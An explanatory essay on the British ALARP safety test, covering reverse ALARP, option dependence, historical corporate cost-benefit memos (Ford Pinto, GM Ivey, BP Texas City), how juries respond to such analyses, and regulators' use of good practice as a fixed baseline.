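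The offshore industry's guidelines give companies more discretion. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), published by the trade association Oil & Gas UK, describes almost the same case under the heading "option dependence". A company can choose between a simple, cheap measure and a more complex, expensive one that reduces the risk further. The expensive measure would be reasonably practicable on its own, but might not be once the company has installed the cheap one. Oil & Gas UK suggests considering other factors, such as how certain each measure's benefit is and whether the measure prevents an accident or only limits the damage. The guidance gives no rule about which measure to assess first.

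ONRSR allows a railway to use a cheaper option if the cost of the more expensive one is grossly disproportionate to the *additional* risk reduction it offers. In the example, choosing A instead of B costs an extra £35,000 and prevents an extra £4,000 of harm, a ratio of 8.75. With a gross disproportion factor of 3, a railway could choose B. HSE's rule, read literally, requires A on the same figures. HSE's condition about grossly disproportionate costs could perhaps be read ONRSR's way, but then HSE's rule against choosing the cheaper option would add nothing to the basic test.

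ONRSR's comparison seems more sensible for a plant that is still being designed, because it shows what the extra money would buy. The comparison is riskier at a plant that already has A, where the company can buy B so that it can remove A.

### Short lives and small steps

The remaining life of a plant can have a similar effect. Suppose a gas detection system breaks down. The repair would cost £100,000 and prevent £5,000 of harm a year, and the disproportion factor is 10. These figures are also invented and ignore discounting.

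| Years the plant has left | Harm the repair would prevent | Cost ÷ benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £100,000 | 1 | The company must repair it |
| 5 | £25,000 | 4 | The company must repair it |
| 1 | £5,000 | 20 | The company may leave it broken |

A worker is in as much danger during the plant's last year as in any other, but the company has fewer years of benefit to set against the cost. Counting fewer years is reasonable if the plant is about to close, and HSE accepts a plant's projected lifetime as one reason an old plant may have fewer protections than a new one. But owners often keep plants running longer than they planned. If the company expected to close within a year, and kept expecting to for ten years, it would never repair the detectors. Over that time the repair would have prevented £50,000 of harm, and its ratio would have been 2.

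Regulators have responded by making companies justify the closing date. The Commission for Energy Regulation expects an operator that relies on a short remaining life to repeat the analysis for several lifetimes. ONRSR is stricter. It accepts an argument based largely on a short life only if the latest possible closing date is "irrevocably fixed", and otherwise the railway has to assume a typical extension.

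Companies can also lose protection through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. HSE warns duty-holders not to assess hazards in isolation or "in a slice of time". Suppose the company in the earlier example has both A and B, and asks two teams to look for savings. The first team reviews A, assuming B will stay, and finds a ratio of 10. The second reviews B, assuming A will stay, and finds that B adds nothing. Each proposal passes, but if the company accepts both, all £20,000 of harm returns. The ratio for removing both is only 2.25, so the company should keep at least one. It would notice this if it reassessed B after deciding to remove A.

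Reassessing after every step does not help if the company approves each change because it is small. If it treats a 5% increase in risk as negligible, ten such changes will raise the risk by 63%. To see the total increase, the company has to compare the plant with how it was before the first change, rather than with how it was last year.

### What regulators and the industry allow

HSE's inspectors of major hazards used to work from a note, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, in which HSE said that relaxation of control measures "will be exceptional". HSE gave two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than originally thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. In both, there is less harm to prevent, but not because the company has added a cheaper safeguard. The note's predecessor, HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP)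 decisions*, contained the same sentence.

HSE has since withdrawn the later note as well. Its general guidelines remain, and in them HSE allows relaxation when circumstances change, without calling it exceptional. HSE does not say whether a company can create that change itself by installing a measure like B. The two examples in the old note suggest that a company cannot, but inspectors can no longer rely on that note as current guidance.

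The offshore and Irish guidelines both discuss reverse ALARP by name, in almost identical words. In their example, which resembles the broken gas detectors, a safety measure has stopped working, the plant has only a few years left, and the operator argues that restoring the measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Commission for Energy Regulation says it will not accept this argument, and Oil & Gas UK calls it "not appropriate". They reason that the operator must meet good practice whatever the result of the cost comparison, and that repairing or reinstalling the measure must be good practice because the operator once installed it. They make an exception if the original reason for the measure has changed, for example because the operator has eliminated the hazard.

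This rule is useful because it covers repairs, where nobody can argue that the money is already spent. The reasoning behind it is weaker, because a company may have installed a measure by mistake or chosen to go beyond good practice, and neither shows that good practice required the measure. HSE allows a company that has exceeded good practice to return to it, and ONRSR allows a railway to remove a control that it can show was unnecessary from the start. It would be more accurate to treat the installation as evidence that somebody once thought the measure worth having, and to expect the company to explain why that is no longer true.

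The rule also fits poorly with the passage on option dependence in the same offshore guidelines. An operator with neither A nor B might install B and then decline A, while one that already has A would have to repair it if it broke, even with B in place. Two platforms facing the same hazard could therefore end up with different levels of protection.

Oil & Gas UK gives two worked examples to distinguish a legitimate change from reverse ALARP. In the first, an unmanned platform has a deluge system, which drenches equipment with water during a fire. Over the years the wells have produced more water and less gas, and the operator has taken some equipment out of use. The system takes a lot of work to maintain, and parts of it may no longer protect anything. The operator uses experimental results and considers every stage of production, including start-up, before concluding that some areas no longer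 contain enough flammable material for the deluge to help. It may then remove the system from those areas. Oil & Gas UK does not regard this as reverse ALARP, because the hazard itself has changed and different safeguards are now good practice. Less maintenance may also lower the risk, since fewer people need to be on the platform.

The second example, pressure safety valves, is harder to reconcile with the rule. These valves stop equipment from bursting. A platform may have many hundreds of them, and workers have to take each one ashore for maintenance. The operator sets a maximum interval between services for each valve, so that the remaining risk stays below a limit it has chosen. At that limit, reducing the risk further would justify spending less than £100, so the operator concludes that more frequent maintenance is not reasonably practicable. It shortens the interval for valves with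 a poor record and does not lengthen it for valves with no record. Other valves can go longer between services than before.

For those valves, the company is using the ALARP comparison to weaken a protection even though the hazard has not changed. Oil & Gas UK argues that the method is consistent with good practice and that better-targeted maintenance reduces the overall risk. This defence is reasonable if the same people are exposed to both the good and the bad valves, since a worker on the platform gains more from closer attention to the bad valves than he loses from longer intervals on the good ones. But it holds only if the company does the extra work on the bad valves as well as saving money on the rest.

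ONRSR would not accept the overall reduction as sufficient. It requires a railway to reduce every risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and does not allow it to neglect a small risk to spend more on a larger one. The operator would have to show that the longer interval was justified for each valve separately, which is the purpose of the £100 limit.

ONRSR is more willing than the other regulators to let a company remove a working control. It describes the occasions as limited, but they include cases where the control costs substantially more to maintain than before, interacts harmfully with another control, or provides less benefit because of "other or new controls". A fits the last case once the company has installed B. ONRSR does object if a railway removes a control to save money without considering whether the control is reasonably practicable. A company that has calculated A's ratio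 has already considered this, so the disproportion factor would decide whether it could remove A.

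## What have companies done with their own cost-benefit analyses of safety?

Companies rarely publish the calculations behind their safety decisions. Most of those now public came out in American lawsuits after someone had died. American law does not use the ALARP test, so none of these companies had to prove gross disproportion. Their documents show how they compared cost with risk in practice, and whether they based their decisions on the comparison.

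### Ford's memo on rollover fires

The best-known example concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970. Its fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision and set the car on fire. *Pinto Madness* (1977), a Mother Jones investigation, reported that Ford had delayed safety changes for years because an internal analysis, which put a price on human life, found them unprofitable. The magazine printed the arithmetic, taken from a 1973 Ford memorandum, in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

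| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.53 million |
| Cost of modifying cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

In the popular version of the story, Ford used this table to decide against an $11 repair to each Pinto. Much the same story appears in law review articles, including MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*.

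Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, corrected this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which was proposing stricter limits on fuel leaks. Ford opposed the proposal. The memo dealt with leaks from cars that roll over, not rear-end collisions, and the heading of the table in Mother Jones names the rollover test. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's American sales by all manufacturers. Ford had been selling the Pinto for about three years when the memo was written.

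Ford also borrowed its figure of $200,000 per death. NHTSA had estimated in 1972 that each road death cost society $200,725, most of it lost earnings, with $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. The Cato Institute's review of *Pricing Lives*, a later book on the subject, traces Ford's figure to damages in wrongful death cases. Schwartz's explanation that Ford took it from NHTSA is more convincing, because the two figures almost match and Ford wrote its analysis for the agency.

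The cost in the table is 2.8 times the benefit. Under ALARP, Ford could have declined the measure if the disproportion factor were 2, HSE's old figure for low risks to the public, but would have had to go ahead if it were 3.

The result also depends on the value placed on a death. If nothing else changed, the benefit would equal the cost at about $690,000 per death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, gives the value used in American transport policy by 2015 as $9.1 million. That is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 money, which would make the benefit more than twice the cost. Much of the rise comes from a change of method, because the later value reflects what people will pay to reduce a risk rather than what they would have earned.

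The memo did not achieve its purpose. NHTSA adopted a rollover test anyway, starting with cars of the 1976 model year.

### What *Grimshaw v Ford* established

The lawsuit that made the Pinto notorious relied on other evidence. In May 1972, a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind, causing it to burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was permanently disfigured. Grush and Saunby wrote their memo the following year, so it cannot have influenced that car's design.

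*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (California Court of Appeal, 1981) summarizes the evidence the jury heard. Ford's crash tests of prototypes had shown that the fuel tank leaked badly after an impact at 21 miles per hour. European and Japanese manufacturers preferred to put a small car's tank above the rear axle, but Ford put it behind the axle to suit the styling, which left only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision. A stronger rear structure and bumper, a smoother axle and more space would together have cost $15.30 a car and protected the tank at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. Witnesses put the speed of the crash in the case at 28 to 37.

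The jury also saw a cost document, though not the famous one. In April 1971 Ford managers discussed a report by company engineers on the financial effect of the proposed federal standard. The engineers recommended delaying the installation of a protective cover or lining on the fuel tanks of all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976. The part would cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The judges concluded that Ford had put off the correction by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Yet their account of the report mentions the savings but no estimate of how many people the delay might kill.

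Such an estimate might not have changed the recommendation. Counting deaths alone, at NHTSA's figure of $200,000 per death, the delay would have had to cause more than 104 deaths for the losses to exceed the savings. At $1.7 million per death, 13 would have been enough.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, dispute that Ford made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. Drawing on company documents and interviews, they argue that the Pinto was a routine product of separate departments, each doing its own job. The appeal judgment does not quite contradict them, because the court only had to find that a jury could reasonably have reached the verdict on the evidence, not rule out every other account. But the 1971 report is hard to explain as a by-product of routine, because it presented senior managers with a delay and the savings from it. Although Schwartz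 criticized the Pinto legend, he thought the verdict plausible.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that sum. Newspapers still report the original $125 million, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy complained in *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010).

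### The Ivey memo

In June 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors (GM), wrote a page and a half on the same subject. He worked in the advance design group at Oldsmobile, the GM division that led the company's work on fuel systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM*, he had also searched a junkyard for wrecked cars to see which fuel systems survived best.

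Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces his reasoning. Ivey assumed that at most 500 people a year died in GM cars in accidents where fuel caught fire and the bodies burned. He valued each death at $200,000, again from a government study, and divided the total among the 41 million GM cars on the road:

500 × $200,000 ÷ 41 million = about $2.40 per car per year

He then asked what it would be worth to prevent every such fire in new cars. GM built about 5 million cars a year, and at the end of a model year those cars made up about 11% of its cars on the road. They would therefore account for 55 of the 500 deaths:

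55 × $200,000 ÷ 5 million = $2.20 per new car

This second calculation is seriously flawed because Ivey counted only the deaths prevented in a car's first year on the road. With 41 million cars in use and 5 million built annually, a car lasted about eight years. Once every car on the road had the improvement, GM would prevent 500 deaths a year by modifying 5 million cars a year, which is worth $20 per car, nine times Ivey's figure.

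The mistake could easily have changed a decision. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents injured people, says GM had estimated that protecting the tanks would cost about $8.59 per vehicle. That is nearly four times Ivey's $2.20 but less than half the corrected figure of $20, so the protection would have been worth buying even under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, provided it prevented at least 43% of the deaths. Another of Ivey's assumptions overstated the benefit, because some of the 500 would have died from the collision even without a fire. He noted that nobody knew how many.

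Beasley Allen also says Ivey subtracted $2.40 from $8.59 to show that GM would save $6.19 per vehicle by doing nothing. Ivey's memo doesn't contain that calculation. The prices of possible repairs came from other GM documents, and people who later read the memo alongside those documents did the subtraction. Ivey ended his memo by warning that a human life can't really be given a value.

It is unclear who Ivey wrote the memo for. GM treated it as a junior engineer's work that had played no part in the company's designs. Mother Jones' *Side-Saddle Madness* (1998) quotes a GM lawyer's interview notes, which record that Ivey "did not do it on his own" and list two people who might have given him the assignment. That suggests somebody at GM wanted the answer, but it doesn't show that anybody acted on it.

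In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. According to the lawyers' account in FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires*, the critical questions were what GM and the rest of the industry had known about fuel tanks when GM designed the car, and a 1973 GM memo that counted deaths by fire helped to answer them. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, attributes the award partly to GM's explicit analysis of the risk of fire and the cost of design changes.

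### The drum at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 comes closer to being a case of a company setting aside established practice. Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The pressure relief system sent the excess to a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such releases, whose stack was open to the air. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the drum overfilled too, and liquid shot out of the stack before it exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

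A flare system would have separated the liquid and burned the gas at a safe height. The Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes several occasions when the refinery could have installed one. The drum dated from the 1950s. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, had a safety standard that barred new drums of this kind and called for phasing out the old ones. In 1992 the federal workplace regulator cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, then dropped the citation. When the drum in the 2005 accident corroded in 1997, Amoco replaced it with an identical one, although switching to a flare would have cost less then because the company had to buy new equipment anyway.

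BP had another opportunity in 2002, when it planned to eliminate the drum as part of an environmental project. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, the Board's lead investigator, Don Holmstrom, says the refinery decided against a flare "to economize". He adds that it skipped a safety review required by federal law, which would probably have considered BP's own policy. BP therefore declined a measure that its own rules called for, without comparing the saving with the risk.

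The effect of wider budget cuts is more disputed. Shortly after the 1999 merger, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at all its refineries. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* adds that in late 2004 refinery executives set a "challenge" to cut another 25% in 2005. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting under both owners had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". BP disagreed, and a spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not found budget decisions to be a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. A general cut does not prove that any particular safeguard was lost because of it. Holmstrom's evidence about the flare is stronger because it concerns one decision about the equipment that failed.

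All of the dead were in or near trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet from the drum. Most were contractors who were working on a different unit and did not need to be so close. The refinery had not finished the hazard reviews that its own procedures required before people moved in. But industry guidance at the time let each company choose its own criteria for siting buildings and set no minimum distance for trailers, so the company can hardly be said to have abandoned an industry rule on distance. The American Petroleum Institute published a separate standard for portable buildings only in 2007, after the Board had asked for one.

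BP had a method for deciding how strong a building should be. In 2010 the journalist Rick Outzen described in the Daily Beast a 2002 BP presentation, obtained by the victims' lawyers, that explained cost-benefit analysis with the story of the three little pigs. In the example, the wolf blows once in a pig's lifetime, and the pig thinks saving itself is worth $1,000. Together these set the "maximum justifiable spend" on a house. The choices ranged from straw to a blast-resistant building, and somebody had written "optimal" beside one that was solid but not blast-resistant.

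The piggy's rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP with a factor of 10, the piggy might have to spend up to $10,000, which could easily buy the stronger house. But the presentation taught a method and did not itself determine where the trailers would stand in 2005.

### Did anyone decide by pricing deaths?

The records only weakly support the usual reading of these stories, that managers put a price on a life and then let customers or workers die. Grush and Saunby did price a death, but they did it to persuade a regulator, which went ahead regardless. Ivey priced one too, but nobody has shown that a manager relied on his answer. Ford's 1971 report and BP's 2002 decision are the best evidence of a company forgoing a protection to save money. In both cases somebody calculated the saving, but the record contains no estimate of the harm.

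If that is typical, the main danger is a calculation that counts the cost of safety but leaves out the benefit. A company that must justify its decision under ALARP cannot do this openly, because it has to divide the cost by the benefit. But a full calculation can still lead to a bad decision. Ivey's contained an error that put safety at a ninth of its actual value, and the official value of preventing a death in the early 1970s would have made many cheap protections seem too expensive.

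These four American documents, from two industries, are a small and unusual sample. They became public because people died and lawyers or investigators looked into the deaths. If a company adds a protection because of its analysis, or removes one and is lucky, there may be no accident or lawsuit, and the analysis stays private. Nobody can tell from cases like these how often internal analyses make products and plants safer or more dangerous.

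None of the cases is a complete example of reverse ALARP. Ford and GM were considering protections that their cars had never had. BP did fall short of a protection it already expected, because it kept an outdated drum after its own standard had called for phasing such drums out. But no one at the refinery seems to have argued that a flare would cost grossly more than it was worth.

### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

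Viscusi thinks jurors punish companies for doing a cost-benefit analysis at all, even when the analysis was sound and the company followed it.

Viscusi's main real example is *Jimenez v. Chrysler Corp.* In 1994 a six-year-old boy, Sergio Jimenez, died when the rear door of his family's minivan opened in a crash and he fell out. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but thought the existing one posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with one child's death, when they should compare the total cost for all vehicles sold with all the deaths the change would prevent.

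A proper comparison might not have helped Chrysler. If it had sold a million of these vans, for example, the better latch would have cost $600,000 in total. At the values American regulators use today, preventing a single death would have justified that cost. The result depends on how often the old latch failed, and jurors had reason to doubt what the company said about that. A federal appeals court overturned the punitive award in 2001.

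Viscusi ran an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service to separate the effect of the analysis from the facts of any one case. Each read about a car accident and said whether the company should pay punitive damages, and how much. He varied whether the company had analysed the risks and costs before deciding against a safety improvement, and what kind of analysis it had done. In some versions, the company followed government agencies' methods and used their higher value for a life.

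A sound analysis did not make participants less likely to award punitive damages. Viscusi goes further in the abstract of the Harvard discussion paper, saying that analyses made such awards more frequent. More surprisingly, participants imposed a larger penalty when the company had placed a higher value on a life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. Jurors who want the punishment to exceed the company's value for a life will choose a larger sum if that value is higher. A company would then do better in court by placing a lower value on its customers' lives.

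Viscusi believes that a company whose analysis shows that a safety measure's costs exceed its benefits should face neither punitive damages nor a negligence claim. ALARP sets a different threshold, and jurors who punish a company for stopping where costs equal benefits may hold a view closer to Lord Justice Asquith's. That would not justify treating that company more harshly than one that made the same choice without weighing costs and benefits.

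Jurors may be harsher on companies that did an analysis partly because it shows the companies knew about the danger. That is a better reason than a dislike of such calculations, since deliberately exposing people to a known danger is worse than overlooking it. But it can't explain why a company that valued life more highly would pay more.

Other researchers have questioned how much the experiment shows about real trials, where jurors hear witnesses and then argue with one another. The study became part of a 2002 book on punitive damages by Viscusi and four co-authors, and the law professor Vidmar wrote a long critical reply to the book. But deliberation among jurors may not help much. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, by Feigenson, summarises the book as finding that awards became larger and less predictable when mock jurors decided together. Judges seem to do somewhat better. In *Jurors,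 Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the public and were less inclined to expect zero risk. Judges also cut or overturned the punitive awards against Ford, GM and Chrysler, so the headline sum greatly overstates what a company can expect to pay.

### The incentive to leave no record

Even a small chance of a billion-dollar award can affect what people write down. Taylor (1993) points out that a plaintiff seeking punitive damages over a defective design must prove that the manufacturer knew of the harm. A manufacturer can make this harder by not researching the hazard. The threat of punishment may therefore discourage an honest study as much as a callous one, since nobody knows before seeing the results which documents will look bad in court.

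GM's later history is at least consistent with this. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi blames GM's lack of systematic thinking about safety on the courts' hostility to earlier analyses. He may be right, but GM also neglected the switch for ordinary reasons, such as poor communication between departments, and one company's behaviour is not enough evidence to separate these causes.

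Taylor proposes a legal privilege that would let a company facing a claim for punitive damages withhold the data from its own safety tests. Viscusi also wants legal protection for risk analyses, along with higher values for the lives at stake. Protection would make it safer for companies to investigate hazards honestly, but it would also shelter a company that found a danger and did nothing. In *Grimshaw*, Ford's crash tests were a large part of the proof that managers knew the tank was dangerous. A privilege as broad as Taylor's might have kept those tests from the jury.

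A milder remedy would let jurors see the analysis but instruct them not to punish the company merely for doing it. Jurors may not follow such an instruction. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi gave mock jurors model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards, and they were unwilling or unable to follow them. In another experiment in the article, the size of the award varied with how the analysis was presented at trial, so a company that explains its reasoning well may face a smaller award.

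British safety law deals with the incentive differently, by putting companies that don't document their reasoning at a disadvantage. A defendant will struggle to meet its burden of proof under section 40 without some record that it considered further precautions, and a safety case shows the regulator an operator's reasoning before any accident. Companies subject to these rules therefore have little to gain from avoiding analysis, but they still have a lot to gain from an analysis that reaches a convenient answer, so inspectors have to be able to recognise one.

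## What does it mean to take good practice as given?

A regulator that has to find the flaws in every cost-benefit analysis that suits a company will miss some, because the company knows its plant better and chooses the assumptions. The main alternative is to limit the decisions in which a company may rely on such an analysis. Under this proposal, the company treats good practice as settled and applies it, and may argue about cost only when considering measures that go further.

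The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, records that operators have "from time to time" used risk calculations and cost-benefit analysis to argue for less protection. Some claimed that lower costs or higher profits more than made up for the extra risk, an argument NOPSEMA does not accept.

### The procedure

The clearest version of the procedure is in HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a policy for inspectors. HSE expects a company to:

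1. review how accidents could happen and how it currently prevents, controls and limits them;
2. identify the relevant good practice;
3. comply with that practice as far as it applies;
4. ask what else would reduce the risk;
5. work out which of these extra measures are reasonably practicable, and adopt them.

The company considers cost only at the fifth step. By then it has already committed to good practice, so the baseline for its calculation includes good practice. HSE wrote these steps for high-hazard sites and other situations that good practice may not fully cover. For more ordinary work, following good practice may be enough to satisfy the law, and the company can stop after the third step.

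Fixing the baseline solves some of the problems with letting a company choose its own. In the earlier example, a company could get rid of the expensive measure A by first buying the cheaper B. If A is good practice, the company must have it whether or not it has bought B. The company also cannot let a standard protection break and then treat the repair as optional. However, the order of assessment still matters for measures that go beyond good practice.

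### What the rule forbids

In its checklist for inspectors, HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against relevant good practice unless the company shows "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. HSE has moved its older ALARP guidelines to the National Archives while it reviews them, but ONR gave its nuclear inspectors almost the same rule in October 2025, requiring the alternative to be "demonstrably equivalent or better".

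Under this rule, the company may choose the cheaper of two measures that protect people equally well. It may not accept slightly less protection to save money, even if the saving is a thousand times the value of the extra harm. This is stricter than *Edwards*, which would excuse the company if it could prove gross disproportion.

The rule is also easier to apply, because the company can compare two measures against the same accident without knowing how often that accident will happen. If the standard sprinkler system stops 90% of fires from spreading, the substitute must stop at least 90%, whether the plant has a fire every ten years or every thousand.

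HSE does not define "unequivocally". A sensible reading is that the conclusion should hold under any plausible assumptions. HSE's 2003 policy has milder wording. A company that wants to control a risk differently must give HSE "assurance" that the risk will be no greater. HSE may have been inconsistent, or it may want stronger evidence from a company that wants to depart from good practice because it costs too much.

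HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or "what is evidently poor engineering". The quoted phrase is vague, but it covers bad designs whose calculated risk is within the limits only because the analyst assumed they would rarely fail. Where an accident could do great harm, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure.

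These rules do not bind the courts, so in principle a company could still argue in court that a standard measure was grossly disproportionate at its own site. It would have the burden of proof and would be arguing against the regulator's published view.

### How a practice earns recognition

British regulators accept several sources of good practice. ONR ranks them by the weight they would probably carry in court.

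| Source, strongest first | Standing |
|---|---|
| Approved Codes of Practice | Special legal status |
| Other guidance published by the regulator | No special status, but likely to persuade a court |
| Other written sources, such as British and international standards and guides from trade associations or professional institutes | Good practice if the regulator recognises them |
| Unwritten practice | Good practice if the regulator recognises it and the industry has a well-defined, established way of doing it |

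If the prosecution proves that a company did not follow the relevant part of an Approved Code of Practice, the court will find it at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in another way. A company that followed the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers.

Before recognising a practice, HSE must be satisfied that it takes account of the risk, the costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible. The practice should remove the hazard or control it with engineering where possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It also needs a clear scope, so that people can tell when it applies.

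A practice can become customary without passing any of these tests, so HSE tells companies not to assume that a universal practice is good enough. An American court took a similar view in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios. At the other extreme, ONR tells its inspectors that they should not normally consider best practice.

Australia's offshore industry has no equivalent of the British codes, because NOPSEMA has not given special status to any code or standard. It treats as good practice any well-defined standard the industry has adopted, along with lessons from accidents that are not yet included in the standards. It warns that a published standard is not always useful or correct, and expects the operator to show that the standard suits its facility. An Australian operator therefore cannot assume that a regulator has already checked whether the standard is strict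 enough.

### An example from a stone workshop

Kitchen fitters often use engineered stone for worktops. The stone can contain a lot of crystalline silica, and breathing in its dust can cause silicosis, an irreversible lung disease. Two young workers died in 2024, which led to calls for action, and in May 2026 HSE issued new guidance and started nationwide inspections (HSE, 2026). HSE wants companies to avoid cutting the stone dry, which, according to its newsletter *Work Right* (2026), can expose workers to significantly more silica than wet methods.

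Suppose a workshop employs five people who cut stone dry. The dust is hazardous, and good practice is to cut wet, so the workshop must change its equipment.

The owner would rather do a calculation first. Wet cutting would cost an extra £12,000 a year. The owner estimates that dry cutting gives each worker a 1 in 1,000 chance of silicosis each year, which wet cutting would remove. HSE's 2003 value for preventing a permanently incapacitating illness is £193,100. The other figures are invented.

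5 × 1/1,000 × £193,100 = about £966 of harm prevented a year

The ratio of cost to benefit is about 12, so the owner could refuse to change even with a disproportion factor of 10. If the chance were 1 in 100, the ratio would be 1.2 and the owner would have to change. The current health of five workers would not show which estimate of the chance is right, because silicosis usually takes years to develop. Under the procedure nobody has to know, because HSE will not accept this calculation as a reason for cutting dry.

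The owner then offers to keep the dry saws but add an extractor fan and masks as a substitute for wet cutting. To pass, the workshop would have to show that on every job, including adjustments in customers' kitchens, its workers breathe in no more silica than they would with wet cutting. A mask protects a worker only if it fits and the worker keeps it on. A low silica reading from one day in the workshop would not be unequivocal evidence, so this substitute fails.

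Another substitute would be to make worktops from a material with no crystalline silica instead of engineered stone. If tests confirm that the new material contains none, cutting it cannot cause silicosis. The owner can show this without estimating how likely silicosis was with engineered stone, and may choose the new material purely because it is cheaper.

The workshop would still have to control any new danger the material brings. HSE treats a risk from a different hazard as separate and needing its own precautions. The switch would be unacceptable if the new risk were greater than the risk from the stone when both are properly controlled.

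If the workshop keeps the stone and cuts it wet, it can use cost-benefit analysis to assess further measures. Suppose the disproportion factor is 10. An enclosed automatic saw would cost £20,000 a year and prevent another £1,000 of harm, a ratio of 20, so the workshop may decline it. Better ventilation would cost £1,500 and prevent £500 of harm, a ratio of 3, so the workshop must install it.

### Why not let the company recalculate?

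HSE's main reason for taking good practice as given is that whoever set the practice has already weighed its cost against the risk. An industry and its regulator can also learn from accidents at many sites, while a single plant may never have had one. And if each company could remake the decision using its own estimates, the companies with the most optimistic ones would have the least protection.

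The original weighing may not have been very careful, however. Under its tests, HSE must take cost into account, but nobody has to calculate it. For an unwritten practice, there may be no record that anyone considered cost at all.

A practice that is worth its cost at a typical site will be poor value at some others. A workshop that cuts one slab a month pays nearly as much for a wet saw as a busy one, but its saw prevents much less harm. Taking good practice as given means accepting some of this waste to avoid relying on unreliable calculations. That seems worthwhile for rare accidents, where the calculations can be wrong by a factor of 100, but less so for common accidents with good statistics.

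Good practice is also much easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a saw has a water supply, but needs specialist help to challenge an estimate of how often a tank will burst. For many familiar dangers, enforcement may matter more than better analysis. Mondaq's *HSE Fatality Statistics 2025/26*, a commentary by the law firm Gateley, reports that 126 workers died in accidents in Great Britain that year, the lowest number on record. Falls from height killed 31 of them, despite extensive rules and guidance on preventing falls. Gateley concludes that companies are failing to apply precautions they already know about. The totals alone can't prove this, but Gateley says investigators commonly find faults consistent with it, such as missing edge protection and poor supervision.

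Even standards that are easy to check need someone to check them. *HSE is broke* (O'Neill, 2026), an article in the campaigning magazine Hazards, argues that HSE is short of money and is cutting enforcement dramatically. If this is right, companies may be able to ignore good practice without having to justify it.

The rule can also save companies work. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) describes an agreement that includes using good practice to avoid unnecessary analysis from first principles.

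### Can good practice keep up?

A company with a better safety method may struggle to prove that the method is better. It can measure a reduction in dust within weeks, but it can't run a similar test to show that a method prevents an explosion that might happen once in 100,000 years. The demand for unequivocal evidence therefore makes old methods hardest to replace where evidence is hardest to get. The company can use the new method alongside the old one, but then it has to pay for both.

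The regulator can solve this by updating the standard. HSE says it must keep reviewing what it accepts as good practice, and expects companies to do the same, but reviews can be slow. Mondaq's *HSE launches review of UK lifting and pressure systems regulations* describes a review in which HSE asks companies whether its rules on lifting equipment and pressure systems reflect modern practice. Those regulations date from 1998 and 2000, and HSE will probably update the supporting codes only when it changes the regulations.

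Other critics worry that standards will rise too easily. They fear that one company will install an expensive device, others will copy it, and in time it will become the minimum for everyone and the starting point for the next improvement. Most of the reasons HSE gives for revising good practice, such as better technology, cheaper controls and stricter laws, would indeed raise standards. HSE only suggests that designers use the best designs as a guide, but NOPSEMA expects a new facility to leave no more risk than the best existing examples of good practice. Under NOPSEMA's approach, one unusually safe platform could therefore raise the standard for all its successors.

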